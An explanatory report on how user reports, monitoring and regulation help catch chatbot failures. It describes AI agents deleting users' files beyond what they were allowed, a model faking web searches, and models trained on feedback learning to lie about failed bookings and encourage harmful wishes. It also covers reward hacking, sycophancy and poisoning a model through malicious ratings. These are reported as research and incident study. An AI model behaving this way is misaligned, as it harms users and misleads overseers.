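In July, users made similar complaints about a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One person lost almost everything on his Mac and another lost a live database, according to Slashdot (2026). OpenAI then investigated "a handful of reports", said Thibault Sottiaux, who works on Codex. He said the deletions most often happened when users had given Codex full access without its usual protections (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to create a temporary folder by redefining the shortcut to the user's home folder, then deleted the home folder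 by mistake.

Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that OpenAI had patched the bug by 20 August. That was about five weeks after Sottiaux's statement but more than five months after the forum posts. The March deletions involved an earlier model and may have had a different cause, but a warning before any large deletion outside the project could have helped both groups of users. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already warned about such risks, but the user reports gave it a specific mechanism to repair.

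Complaints about public chatbots can bring an even faster response. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on X after an update. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI switched it off after 16 hours and traced the behaviour to a few lines of outdated instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people. iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reports that the company thanked X users whose feedback had helped identify the abuse. But xAI also said its own staff had seen the posts that morning, and posts praising Hitler on a major social network would have attracted attention even without a reporting button.

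### What tests and monitoring find

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. The model found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. In 12%, the user's reaction made the failure plain, and the other 9% were mixed. A company that watched only for complaints and corrections would miss most of these failures.

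The 79% is probably too high for longer conversations. Most people in the data sent just one message and so had no later chance to object. Among those who sent more, about 50% of failures were invisible. Newer models also fail less often. Potts and Sudhof had four of them answer 2,000 of the old questions, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to below 10%. They class most of the remaining failures as invisible too, but this test had no users to react to the new answers.

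Skilled users make more failures visible. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) finds that 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least fluent users, compared with 22.1% among the most fluent, who push back more often. Potts and Sudhof found the strongest association with visible failures in software development. This helps explain why the best-documented fixes involve programming tools, whose users can often run the code and see it fail. Programmers lose this advantage when they leave an agent unattended. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ warned that a drop in quality can then go unnoticed for several tasks.

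Automated monitoring doesn't depend on user complaints. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to study conversations with Claude in bulk. A model summarises each conversation, clustering software groups the summaries, and a model then names the groups and arranges them into broader subjects. Analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. In a test, the system correctly categorised 94% of nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose subjects the researchers already knew.

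Anthropic has used Clio to find abuse that no user was likely to report. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each conversation looked harmless, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, and Anthropic banned the network. Anthropic also used Clio to find mistakes in its other safety software, which had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and players discussing combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material.

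Clio is better at showing what people do with Claude than whether Claude's answers are right. Dangerous advice about bleach would probably end up in the same group as good advice, unless someone had asked Clio to look for chemical errors. Tamkin and colleagues also say that Clio can't show what happens after a conversation ends and isn't useful for finding very rare behaviour. In ordinary use, Clio discards small groups to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how such summaries can leak private information, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a group small enough to remove. Anthropic turns this limit off for safety investigations. Clio existed months before the three bugs of August 2025, but Anthropic's account of the bugs doesn't mention Clio.

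Tests before release have improved too. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method that OpenAI tried on its GPT-5 models. The company takes real conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply. Software then checks these replies for bad behaviour. The new model is much less likely to recognise this kind of test than a conventional one. When researchers asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of the simulated conversations, close to the share of real conversations it labelled as tests.

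The method would have caught a fault in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. Users who got the right answer would have had little reason to suspect this, but the automated check found it when researchers reran the release afterwards. The method underestimated how common the fault would be in GPT-5.4, forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2.

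In September 2026, OpenAI said that the industry's monitoring wasn't good enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026). Monitoring also helps only if somebody sees the results in time. When Adler ran OpenAI's safety tools on the transcript, they flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, but by then the delusions were over.

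User reports have the clearest advantage over simulations when failures are rare but impossible to miss. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations probably wouldn't appear in a simulation of one million. A chatbot with 10 million conversations a day would produce that failure about once a day. If it wiped a user's home folder, the user would notice and might well post about it. OpenAI started investigating GPT-5.6 after only a handful of such reports. If the chatbot instead pretended to search the web once a day, users might never report it.

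## When user ratings are used to train the model

Users noticed the faults in Claude but had little part in causing them. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, users' ratings probably helped cause the flattery that other users then complained about. This can happen when a company uses ratings to train a model as well as to look for problems.

### How a thumbs-up becomes a reward

User ratings enter training at a stage called reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI combines several scores, called reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

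No user has seen the answers that a model writes during training, so the company has to predict how users would rate them. It can do this by training a second model, called a reward model, on past ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained on heart reactions in Meta's chatbot. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so the researchers built a set of a million examples in which a tenth had a heart.

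Here is an invented example. Someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan, and the model writes two answers. The candid one scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted ratings. The flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings carry a share *w* of the weight and the main signal carries the rest, the totals are:

- Candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*
- Flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

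| Weight on ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| One third | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The flattering answer wins once ratings carry more than a third of the weight, but it can also win without any increase in that weight. With 70% of the weight on the main signal and 30% on ratings, the candid answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69. Suppose the company then moves 20 percentage points from the main signal to a third signal, for up-to-date information. Both answers score 0.5 on the new signal, but the flattering answer now wins by 0.67 to 0.65. The team that added the third signal could have tested it carefully without finding any link to flattery.

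### The GPT-4o update

The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One was an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment. It doesn't appear to have published a comparison with the same update without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

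Ratings then misled OpenAI a second time, because the favourable A/B test relied partly on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. These ratings were weak evidence that the update was good, since training had just pushed the model towards answers that get thumbs-ups. OpenAI still trusted the test results over the unease of its expert testers, some of whom were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy.

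The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend, staff monitored how people used the model while users complained publicly that it was sucking up to them, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) mentions one of the sillier examples, a choice between a favourite kitchen appliance and the safety of five animals, but warns that an overly agreeable chatbot could endanger people who trust it too much.

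On Sunday 27 April, Sam Altman wrote on X that recent updates had made GPT-4o's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". To reduce the flattery, OpenAI late that night changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and thanked everyone who had spoken up. Its longer account, published on 2 May, lists user feedback among the things staff watched that weekend, but doesn't separate clicks from written complaints. Since the clicks in the A/B test had looked good, the complaints were probably more important.

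A thumbs-up on a flattering answer accurately records that someone enjoyed it. But when a company averages these ratings into a score, a thousand pleased users outweigh one who recognized the flattery as a problem. A written complaint that ChatGPT praises every idea can be useful even if only one person makes it, because staff can check it by giving the chatbot a few bad ideas.

Besides adding tests for sycophancy, OpenAI promised to make several changes:

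- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or a bad personality, can now block a release even when the A/B tests look good.
- Some updates first go to volunteers who want to give OpenAI direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

### Experiments on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had described the danger a few months earlier in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. (This is a different team from the one that simulated the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 models.) They trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on satisfaction ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. After each round of conversations, training made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

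| Setting | What pleased the simulated users | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Hearing nothing about a failed booking | To claim that it had succeeded |
| Advice on a risky choice | Taking the risk and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

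The model had been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost every setting, but it began to behave harmfully within a few rounds. In a further test of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of this kind. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A company checking a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also often showed no change, even in the researchers' most harmful models.

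Two remedies worked less well than the researchers expected. Adding ordinary safety data did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

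The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they call the setting about risky choices unrealistic. The experiments can't measure how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. But they show that a company can't count on the rarity of such users to prevent the problem, because a model can learn to identify them during training.

### What happened with real users

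Han and colleagues studied training on user ratings by testing three versions of Meta's chatbot with the public. The versions differed only in the weight that training gave to predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version handled at least a million prompts.

The lower weight raised the number of hearts by 9.7%, and the higher weight raised it by 28%, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. In tests before the trial, the helpfulness score fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one, and the safety score fell too. The chatbot became more cheerful and began saying goodbye too much. The word "bye" appeared in 0.7% of the original version's messages, 2.0% with the lower weight and 2.8% with the higher one. With the higher weight, the chatbot sometimes said it on every turn.

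People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye without first doing whatever had pleased the user. This is called reward hacking, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines as getting a high predicted reward without a correspondingly high true value. An earlier review, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), points out that reward models learn what people approve of, which may not be what benefits them.

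Ratings of Claude point to a more serious problem than needless goodbyes, which are easy to spot and mostly harmless. *Who's in Charge?* looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a delusion. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to these conversations, and also to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief because of Claude.

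A company that trained directly on these clicks would risk encouraging delusions. However, when Anthropic tested a reward model on 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt Claude into such answers, choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common they were. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may have offset some of the users' preferences.

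### How much of the feedback is noise

Even without flattery, ratings can also be poor training data because some complaints apply only to the person who made them. A person who asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan has a fair point, but the model shouldn't start giving everyone vegan recipes. A 2026 study used a language model to label users' corrections and complaints in real conversations, and only 48% were labeled as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question.

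Praise can be a worse training signal. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied how users replied to answers in two large collections of chatbot conversations. In one collection, the requests that led to praise were lower in quality than average. Many came from people who were trying to get round the model's safeguards and praised it when it complied. Training on that praise would reward failures that users enjoy and so don't report.

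Liu and colleagues also had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had criticised, either using the criticism or starting afresh, and then trained smaller models on the results. Using the criticism raised the score of one of these models, Vicuna, from 6.38 to 6.86 on a test of 80 short questions, but lowered it from 28.0 to 23.4 on harder questions. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

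*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), the source of the 48% figure, argues that this pessimism comes partly from bad measurement. The researchers planted errors in 2,000 answers and asked two models to improve the answers with and without feedback. The stronger model fixed 96% of the errors with feedback and 86% without. In real conversations, it resolved 89% of users' complaints with feedback and 70% without.

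Researchers usually compare such answers by asking another model which is better. In the real conversations where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judging model chose that answer 34% of the time. Improvements in style seemed to influence its choices. Using such judges could have made useful feedback look worthless in earlier studies.

The value of feedback also depended on how much it said. This test used the planted errors, and the range covers the two models.

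| What the feedback said | Extra errors fixed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 3 to 10 |
| What is wrong with it | 6 to 17 |
| How to fix it | 9 to 32 |

A thumbs-down resembles the first row, and a good user report resembles the second or third. But the feedback in this test came from a model that knew what the error was, and users are often less sure. The experiment also measured whether a model could repair one answer, and didn't train it to do better next time. For the real conversations, human checkers and the software agreed on which complaints had been resolved only modestly more often than they would have by chance.

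### Malicious ratings

Some people may rate answers dishonestly to change the model. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a person with an ordinary account could in principle do this using only prompts and votes. In their tests on small open models, when 200 of 2,000 training examples were malicious, a model chose a false claim about an invented animal on as many as 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. The model's general knowledge scores barely changed, so a routine test wouldn't have revealed the tampering.

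Adding honest ratings gave little protection. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack. A company therefore can't assume that ratings from many sincere users will outweigh those from a determined attacker, or from an organised complaint campaign that starts using the rating buttons.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 examples were malicious, the model repeated the claim about the animal in only 16% of answers. Insecure programming habits were easier to plant and appeared in 60% of its solutions to open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues couldn't test commercial chatbots, whose developers may filter ratings or mix them with other signals. They contacted the major developers about the weakness. Developers could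 limit how many ratings each account can contribute, though an attacker could open more accounts.

### Safer ways to use ratings

A company can collect ratings without training its model to maximise them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Meta's account of its chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, concludes that predictions of whether users will click thumbs-up are unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. Users often rate the final answer but not the clarifying question before it, so the predictions favour a long answer over a useful question. Users also tend to click at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. Meta still uses the predictions as one extra score when choosing which answers to train on, so they still have a limited influence on the model.

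Meta adopted another precaution after a reward model scored one version's answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, but real users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The company now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. Engagement grew again in the next three versions, which is some evidence that the limit works, but engagement measures how much people use a chatbot, not whether it is good for them.

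Ratings can also help a company decide which conversations to examine. *Who's in Charge?* classified more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude and found that potentially harmful patterns had become more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The paper could not establish whether the cause was the model, its users or a change in who gave ratings. Users tended to rate these conversations positively, so a team that examined only the thumbs-downs would have missed many of them.

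Using ratings to approve new versions is riskier. Across ten past versions of Meta's chatbot, the predicted number of hearts closely tracked the number users later gave (a correlation of 0.95). Han and colleagues propose blocking any version that would get fewer hearts, alongside checks on safety and accuracy. The flattering GPT-4o would probably have passed the hearts check easily.

If a company does train on ratings, it can set a minimum score for the other signals. In the invented example, the company could reject any answer that scores below 0.7 on the main signal. The flattering answer scores 0.6, so it would be rejected however much users liked it. Han and colleagues suggest a similar rule for hearts but haven't tested it. The rule would fail if the main signal also gave flattering answers high scores.

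In its first account, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The company doesn't appear to have published how it measures this or whether doing so has reduced sycophancy. The ratings of Claude suggest that waiting to ask for ratings would help with some harms. Conversations in which people had acted on Claude's advice and seemed to regret it, such as by sending a message it had drafted, got far fewer thumbs-ups than average. But people who had adopted a false belief still rated the conversation highly, and someone deep in a delusion might do the same a month later. Counting how many users return would be no better, since people can return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

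Having people read users' written reports addresses this more directly, because a reader can recognise when a delighted user is describing a delusion. OpenAI has promised to let staff's judgement block a release, which could give such a reader some power. But OpenAI hasn't shown how much its new review process contributed to making GPT-5 less validating.

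## Reports to regulators, public databases and researchers

A user who reports a bad answer only to the AI company depends on that company to act. CCDH's researchers sent OpenAI 20 reports and got one vague reply. A company can fix a problem without telling anyone, or decide that the answer was acceptable, and few laws require it to do more.

Reporting to one company also does little for another company's users. Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one AI system is often present in similar ones. ChatGPT and Alexa have both told people to mix bleach and vinegar, but OpenAI wouldn't normally see complaints sent to Amazon. When Longpre and colleagues compared reporting systems for FLARE-AI, they found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

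An outside organisation has no product to protect and can publish what it learns. A regulator may also be able to demand documents or impose a fine. Even one researcher can get a better response from a company than a customer can, as Adler did when he asked OpenAI about Allan Brooks's conversation.

Outsiders can't see a company's logs or usage figures, and they can't change its model. The missing data matter less when users hold the evidence themselves. Dai and colleagues describe FairFare, a project that collects pay data from rideshare drivers. The data helped drivers organise and influenced legislation.

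### Where a user could report in late 2026

The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database. According to a note on its website, the founder began work on it in 2018 because the aviation and nuclear power industries learned systematically from their failures, while AI companies kept repeating each other's mistakes. Anyone can submit an incident involving any company's system, anonymously if they wish. But the database collects incidents that have appeared in the news, so a user with only a private screenshot would probably need to get a journalist to report it first. The Alexa answer about mould would qualify more easily, since several news sites covered it.

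Many entries concern how people use AI rather than what it gets wrong, such as one Dai and colleagues mention about police in New Orleans using banned facial recognition software. The database can show that a kind of harm exists, but it gives little indication of how often a particular chatbot causes it. Another database, AVID, takes cases from users about any company's system, so it's a more natural place to report a bad answer that never made the news. Longpre and colleagues found no process at either database for passing reports to the companies concerned.

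The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI-related news from around the world. When Longpre and colleagues checked in July 2025, it had no public reporting form, so users could reach it only through the press. Some countries, including the Netherlands, were using its reporting framework to share information internally.

#### Complaints under the EU's AI Act

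Article 85 of the EU's AI Act allows any person or organisation to complain to a public authority if they have grounds to think that someone has broken the Act. This right has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The authority must take complaints into account when it monitors the market, but the article doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision. Some countries were slow to set up their authorities, which the European Union gave as one reason for postponing other parts of the Act.

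A bad answer usually doesn't break the Act. No article forbids poor cleaning advice, for example. A user would have a stronger complaint about a chatbot that hid that it was an AI or used manipulative techniques to cause serious harm, because the Act has rules against both.

Complaints about the biggest services may end up with the European Commission. The 2026 amendment gives its AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. This probably includes ChatGPT, which the Commission has classed as a very large search engine. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the office has four months to say whether it will. The office can demand information, carry out inspections and impose fines, so it could obtain the logs and usage figures that other outsiders lack.

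Article 73 of the Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents involving their systems to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The article has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk start only in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). It is therefore unclear whether any company has to report yet.

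That article's draft guidance doesn't cover the most powerful general-purpose models, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Developers of those models must separately report serious incidents under Article 55. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates the template for these reports to November 2025.

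Neither duty includes a reporting form for users. A user's complaint could still alert a company to an incident it must report, if someone there recognises it as one. The support staff who told Brooks how to change his chatbot's settings might not have recognised such an incident in his complaint.

Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. The protections cover people who learn of a breach through their work, so they would help a contractor who reads ChatGPT conversations more than someone who uses ChatGPT at home.

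#### California's portal

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to take reports of "critical safety incidents" from developers and the public. The term covers four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to an advanced model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this leads to death or injury.
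- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as an AI-run cyberattack.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

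An answer that led one person to breathe chlorine gas would almost certainly not count, even if that person died. Users would also rarely have evidence of events that do count, because most would happen inside the company or on its servers. The portal is more likely to be useful to researchers and employees.

The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. It accepts reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and the law exempts them from public records requests. From January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, so the summary won't reflect any report from the public that the office hasn't reviewed.

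The same law has a modest provision that is more relevant to ordinary users. When developers release an advanced model, they must publish a way for people to contact them, though the law doesn't say they must reply.

| Route | Would it take a bad answer that hurt nobody? | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Probably only after news coverage | The database may publish it |
| AVID | Yes, if it reveals a flaw | The database may publish it |
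| OECD monitor | Not directly from a user | The monitor may pick up a news story |
| Complaint under the EU AI Act | Only if it suggests a breach of the Act | The authority takes it into account |
| California's portal | Almost never | The office may review it in confidence |

Regulators, public databases and researchers are not very well suited to handling reports of ordinary bad outputs. The public databases accept the widest range of problems but can't make a company do anything. Regulators have more power but cover a much narrower range of problems.

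The United States has national systems for reporting aviation incidents and medical-device failures, but none for AI. In December 2025 the Future Society, a nonprofit, was calling for one, mainly so that companies could report incidents and learn from each other's, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, proposes combining mandatory and voluntary reports from organisations with a public channel for reports from users.

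### One form for many recipients

FLARE-AI is an attempt to connect these routes. Its creators compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found five recurring problems:

1. *People don't know where to report.* Many AI researchers were unaware of OpenAI's and Anthropic's own channels, let alone those of security organisations.
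2. *Organisations accept different things.* Google defines four kinds of attack using prompts but accepts only three in its programme for security flaws. It sends complaints about content elsewhere.
3. *Forms ask for different information.* One of OpenAI's forms has seven fields, while one from MITRE, a US research organisation, has 53. Most ask only for the model's name, although engineers also need to know its version and whether the person used it through a website, an app or another company's product.
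4. *Reports stay where people send them.* Someone who finds the same flaw in five chatbots may have to fill in five forms.
5. *Few forms warn people about illegal evidence.* Someone reporting that an image generator produces sexual images of children could break the law by attaching one.

Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, and eight share reports or coordinate with other organisations. OpenAI's web form for general users to report content does neither.

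Longpre and colleagues also found that developers who receive reports wanted enough detail to sort and reproduce a problem, while security researchers warned that too many compulsory questions would put people off reporting. Their form is meant to satisfy both groups by asking each person only what is relevant to their case.

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intentions could exploit the flaw, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. If the case involves such material, the report stops there and the form directs the person to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions follow. For Alexa's advice, both answers would probably be no if nobody had yet followed it, and the form would treat it as a hazard, meaning something that could lead to an incident.

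The form has up to 30 fields but requires only six answers. Two of the questions are about how serious the problem is, one for an individual and one for society. Researchers had suggested separating them because a problem such as sycophancy can look minor in one conversation but do a lot of harm across millions.

After filling in the form, the user can download the report or send it to several recipients at once, choosing from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. The form suggests some recipients based on the product and the type of problem. It produces a standard file that recipients' software can read. By default, FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy, which avoids creating one large store of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal.

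This would solve the problem of knowing where to send a report, but it can't make the recipients act. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. In their trials, security researchers used it to report flaws they had already found, so the trials don't show how easily a worried parent could use it. People who don't press thumbs-down are unlikely to fill in even a short form. FLARE-AI also doesn't prepare reports for particular regulators, so it wouldn't replace a complaint under the AI Act.

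The project grew out of a broader set of demands. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) called for standard flaw reports, for developers to accept reports on a much wider range of flaws and promise not to sue honest researchers, and for better ways to distribute reports to everyone affected. Longpre and Appel explain that a coordination centre could distribute the reports, and would also decide how long to keep a dangerous flaw secret while companies fixed it.

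FLARE-AI supplies the standard report and some of the distribution, but developers have to make the legal promise. That promise matters because a company's terms may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, which researchers sometimes need to do to show that a flaw is real. A researcher who tests a chatbot with 10,000 questions has more reason to worry about such terms than a user who sends in one screenshot.

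### Why reports led to action in other fields

Longpre and colleagues think that flaw reporting for AI is decades behind flaw reporting for software. Other industries have also had public reporting for decades, and its results have depended heavily on what happens after a report arrives.

The vaccine database VAERS works because health officials look for patterns in it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration run it, and an unusual number of reports about one vaccine can prompt them to investigate. In 1999, US officials suspended the use of a rotavirus vaccine for infants after VAERS received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage, and later studies confirmed the link. The reports didn't prove that the vaccine was responsible, but the people reading them had the authority to pause its use while they investigated whether it was.

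Pilots, air traffic controllers and others use NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System to report mistakes and near misses, including their own. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't punish someone for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days. This gives people a strong reason to report things that nobody else would discover. NASA can't ground an aircraft or change a rule, but it can alert the regulator and others who can.

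Companies must respond to complaints that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards to them, a guarantee that chatbot users lack. Dai and colleagues think this focus on individual cases has limited the wider effect of the bureau's complaint database, and they know of no further enforcement or legislation that resulted from it. Academics have found troubling patterns by analysing the complaints together, so the data could have supported broader action.

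The agency has said for years that it uses complaints to help supervise companies, enforce the law and write rules, and it shares them with other state and federal agencies. This makes the claim by Dai and colleagues look too strong. But this general statement doesn't show how often complaints were the reason for a case, since investigators also use inspections, tips and companies' own records. The surge in complaints in 2025 will have made that even harder to tell.

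Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had no official power over YouTube when it studied the site in 2020 and 2021. Volunteers used a browser extension called RegretsReporter to flag videos they wished they hadn't watched. The combined reports showed that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. Publicity led YouTube to respond publicly, but the company never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study, so Mozilla couldn't check whether anything had improved.

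The four differ most clearly in whether someone who can act on the reports is committed to looking at them. Vaccine officials have that job, and NASA can directly contact the people who do. Mozilla had to create enough publicity to get YouTube's attention. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) makes the related point that incident reporting in health care works best when it leads to standard corrective actions.

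### Which of these conditions apply to AI

AI should be easier to fix than a vaccine in one respect, because a developer can replace a model that people are already using, while officials can't take back a dose already given. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day. An effective regulator could agree in advance on a few standard responses, such as restoring the previous version, adding a warning or turning off a feature.

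Health officials can estimate how many people have had a vaccine, but only OpenAI could know how many people have asked ChatGPT about cleaning products. Unlike a vaccine, a chatbot can also change after its release without users noticing, so an investigator who tries to reproduce a month-old answer may be testing a different model. Reports would be much more useful to outsiders if every answer came with a version number and companies had to give regulators usage figures.

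The kind of protection from punishment that NASA offers is relevant to only some of the people who report AI flaws. Pilots risk their careers by admitting a mistake, and AI company employees and researchers may face similar risks, but most chatbot users don't. Users are more likely to worry about strangers reading their conversations, so letting them remove private details would probably help them more than immunity.

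Some of the conditions are institutional. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) argues that a reporting system for AI must align people's incentives, handle large numbers of reports efficiently and fit in with existing government systems. Aligning incentives is difficult because a company that searches thoroughly for failures and reports them honestly can seem more dangerous than one that doesn't look. Handling reports efficiently would become urgent if hundreds of millions of chatbot users could complain to one public agency, particularly if they used AI to write the complaints.

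A central office that passes reports to existing regulators may be more achievable than a large new agency. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that the harms can take many forms and arise in many settings. A single AI regulator would need experts in fields as different as household chemistry and psychosis. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that existing regulators could deal with some of the risks that reports reveal, without new powers specific to AI. The central office could send a report about a medical scribe to the regulator that already oversees medical software, and keep the cases that no other regulator covers.

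Requiring AI companies to respond to complaints, as the finance agency does with financial companies, could also help, even if it produced no statistics. If a public body had forwarded Brooks's complaint with a deadline for a proper answer, OpenAI would have had to find someone to take responsibility for it.

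## What one person's report contributes

How much one user's report of a bad chatbot answer matters depends on how the company responds to reports. A user can reasonably doubt that reporting is worth a minute, because a company that acts only after thousands of complaints will do the same thing whether or not that user complains. Two simple models of the company's response lead to very different conclusions about how justified this doubt is.

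### The lottery and the threshold

In the lottery model, any report may be the one that gets acted on. Suppose each report independently has a 5% chance of reaching somebody who recognises the fault and fixes it. After *n* reports, the chance of a fix is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, and the *n*th report adds 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ to that chance.

| Report | Percentage points it adds | Chance of a fix so far |
|---|---|---|
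| 1st | 5.0 | 5% |
| 10th | 3.2 | 40% |
| 50th | 0.4 | 92% |
| 100th | 0.03 | 99% |

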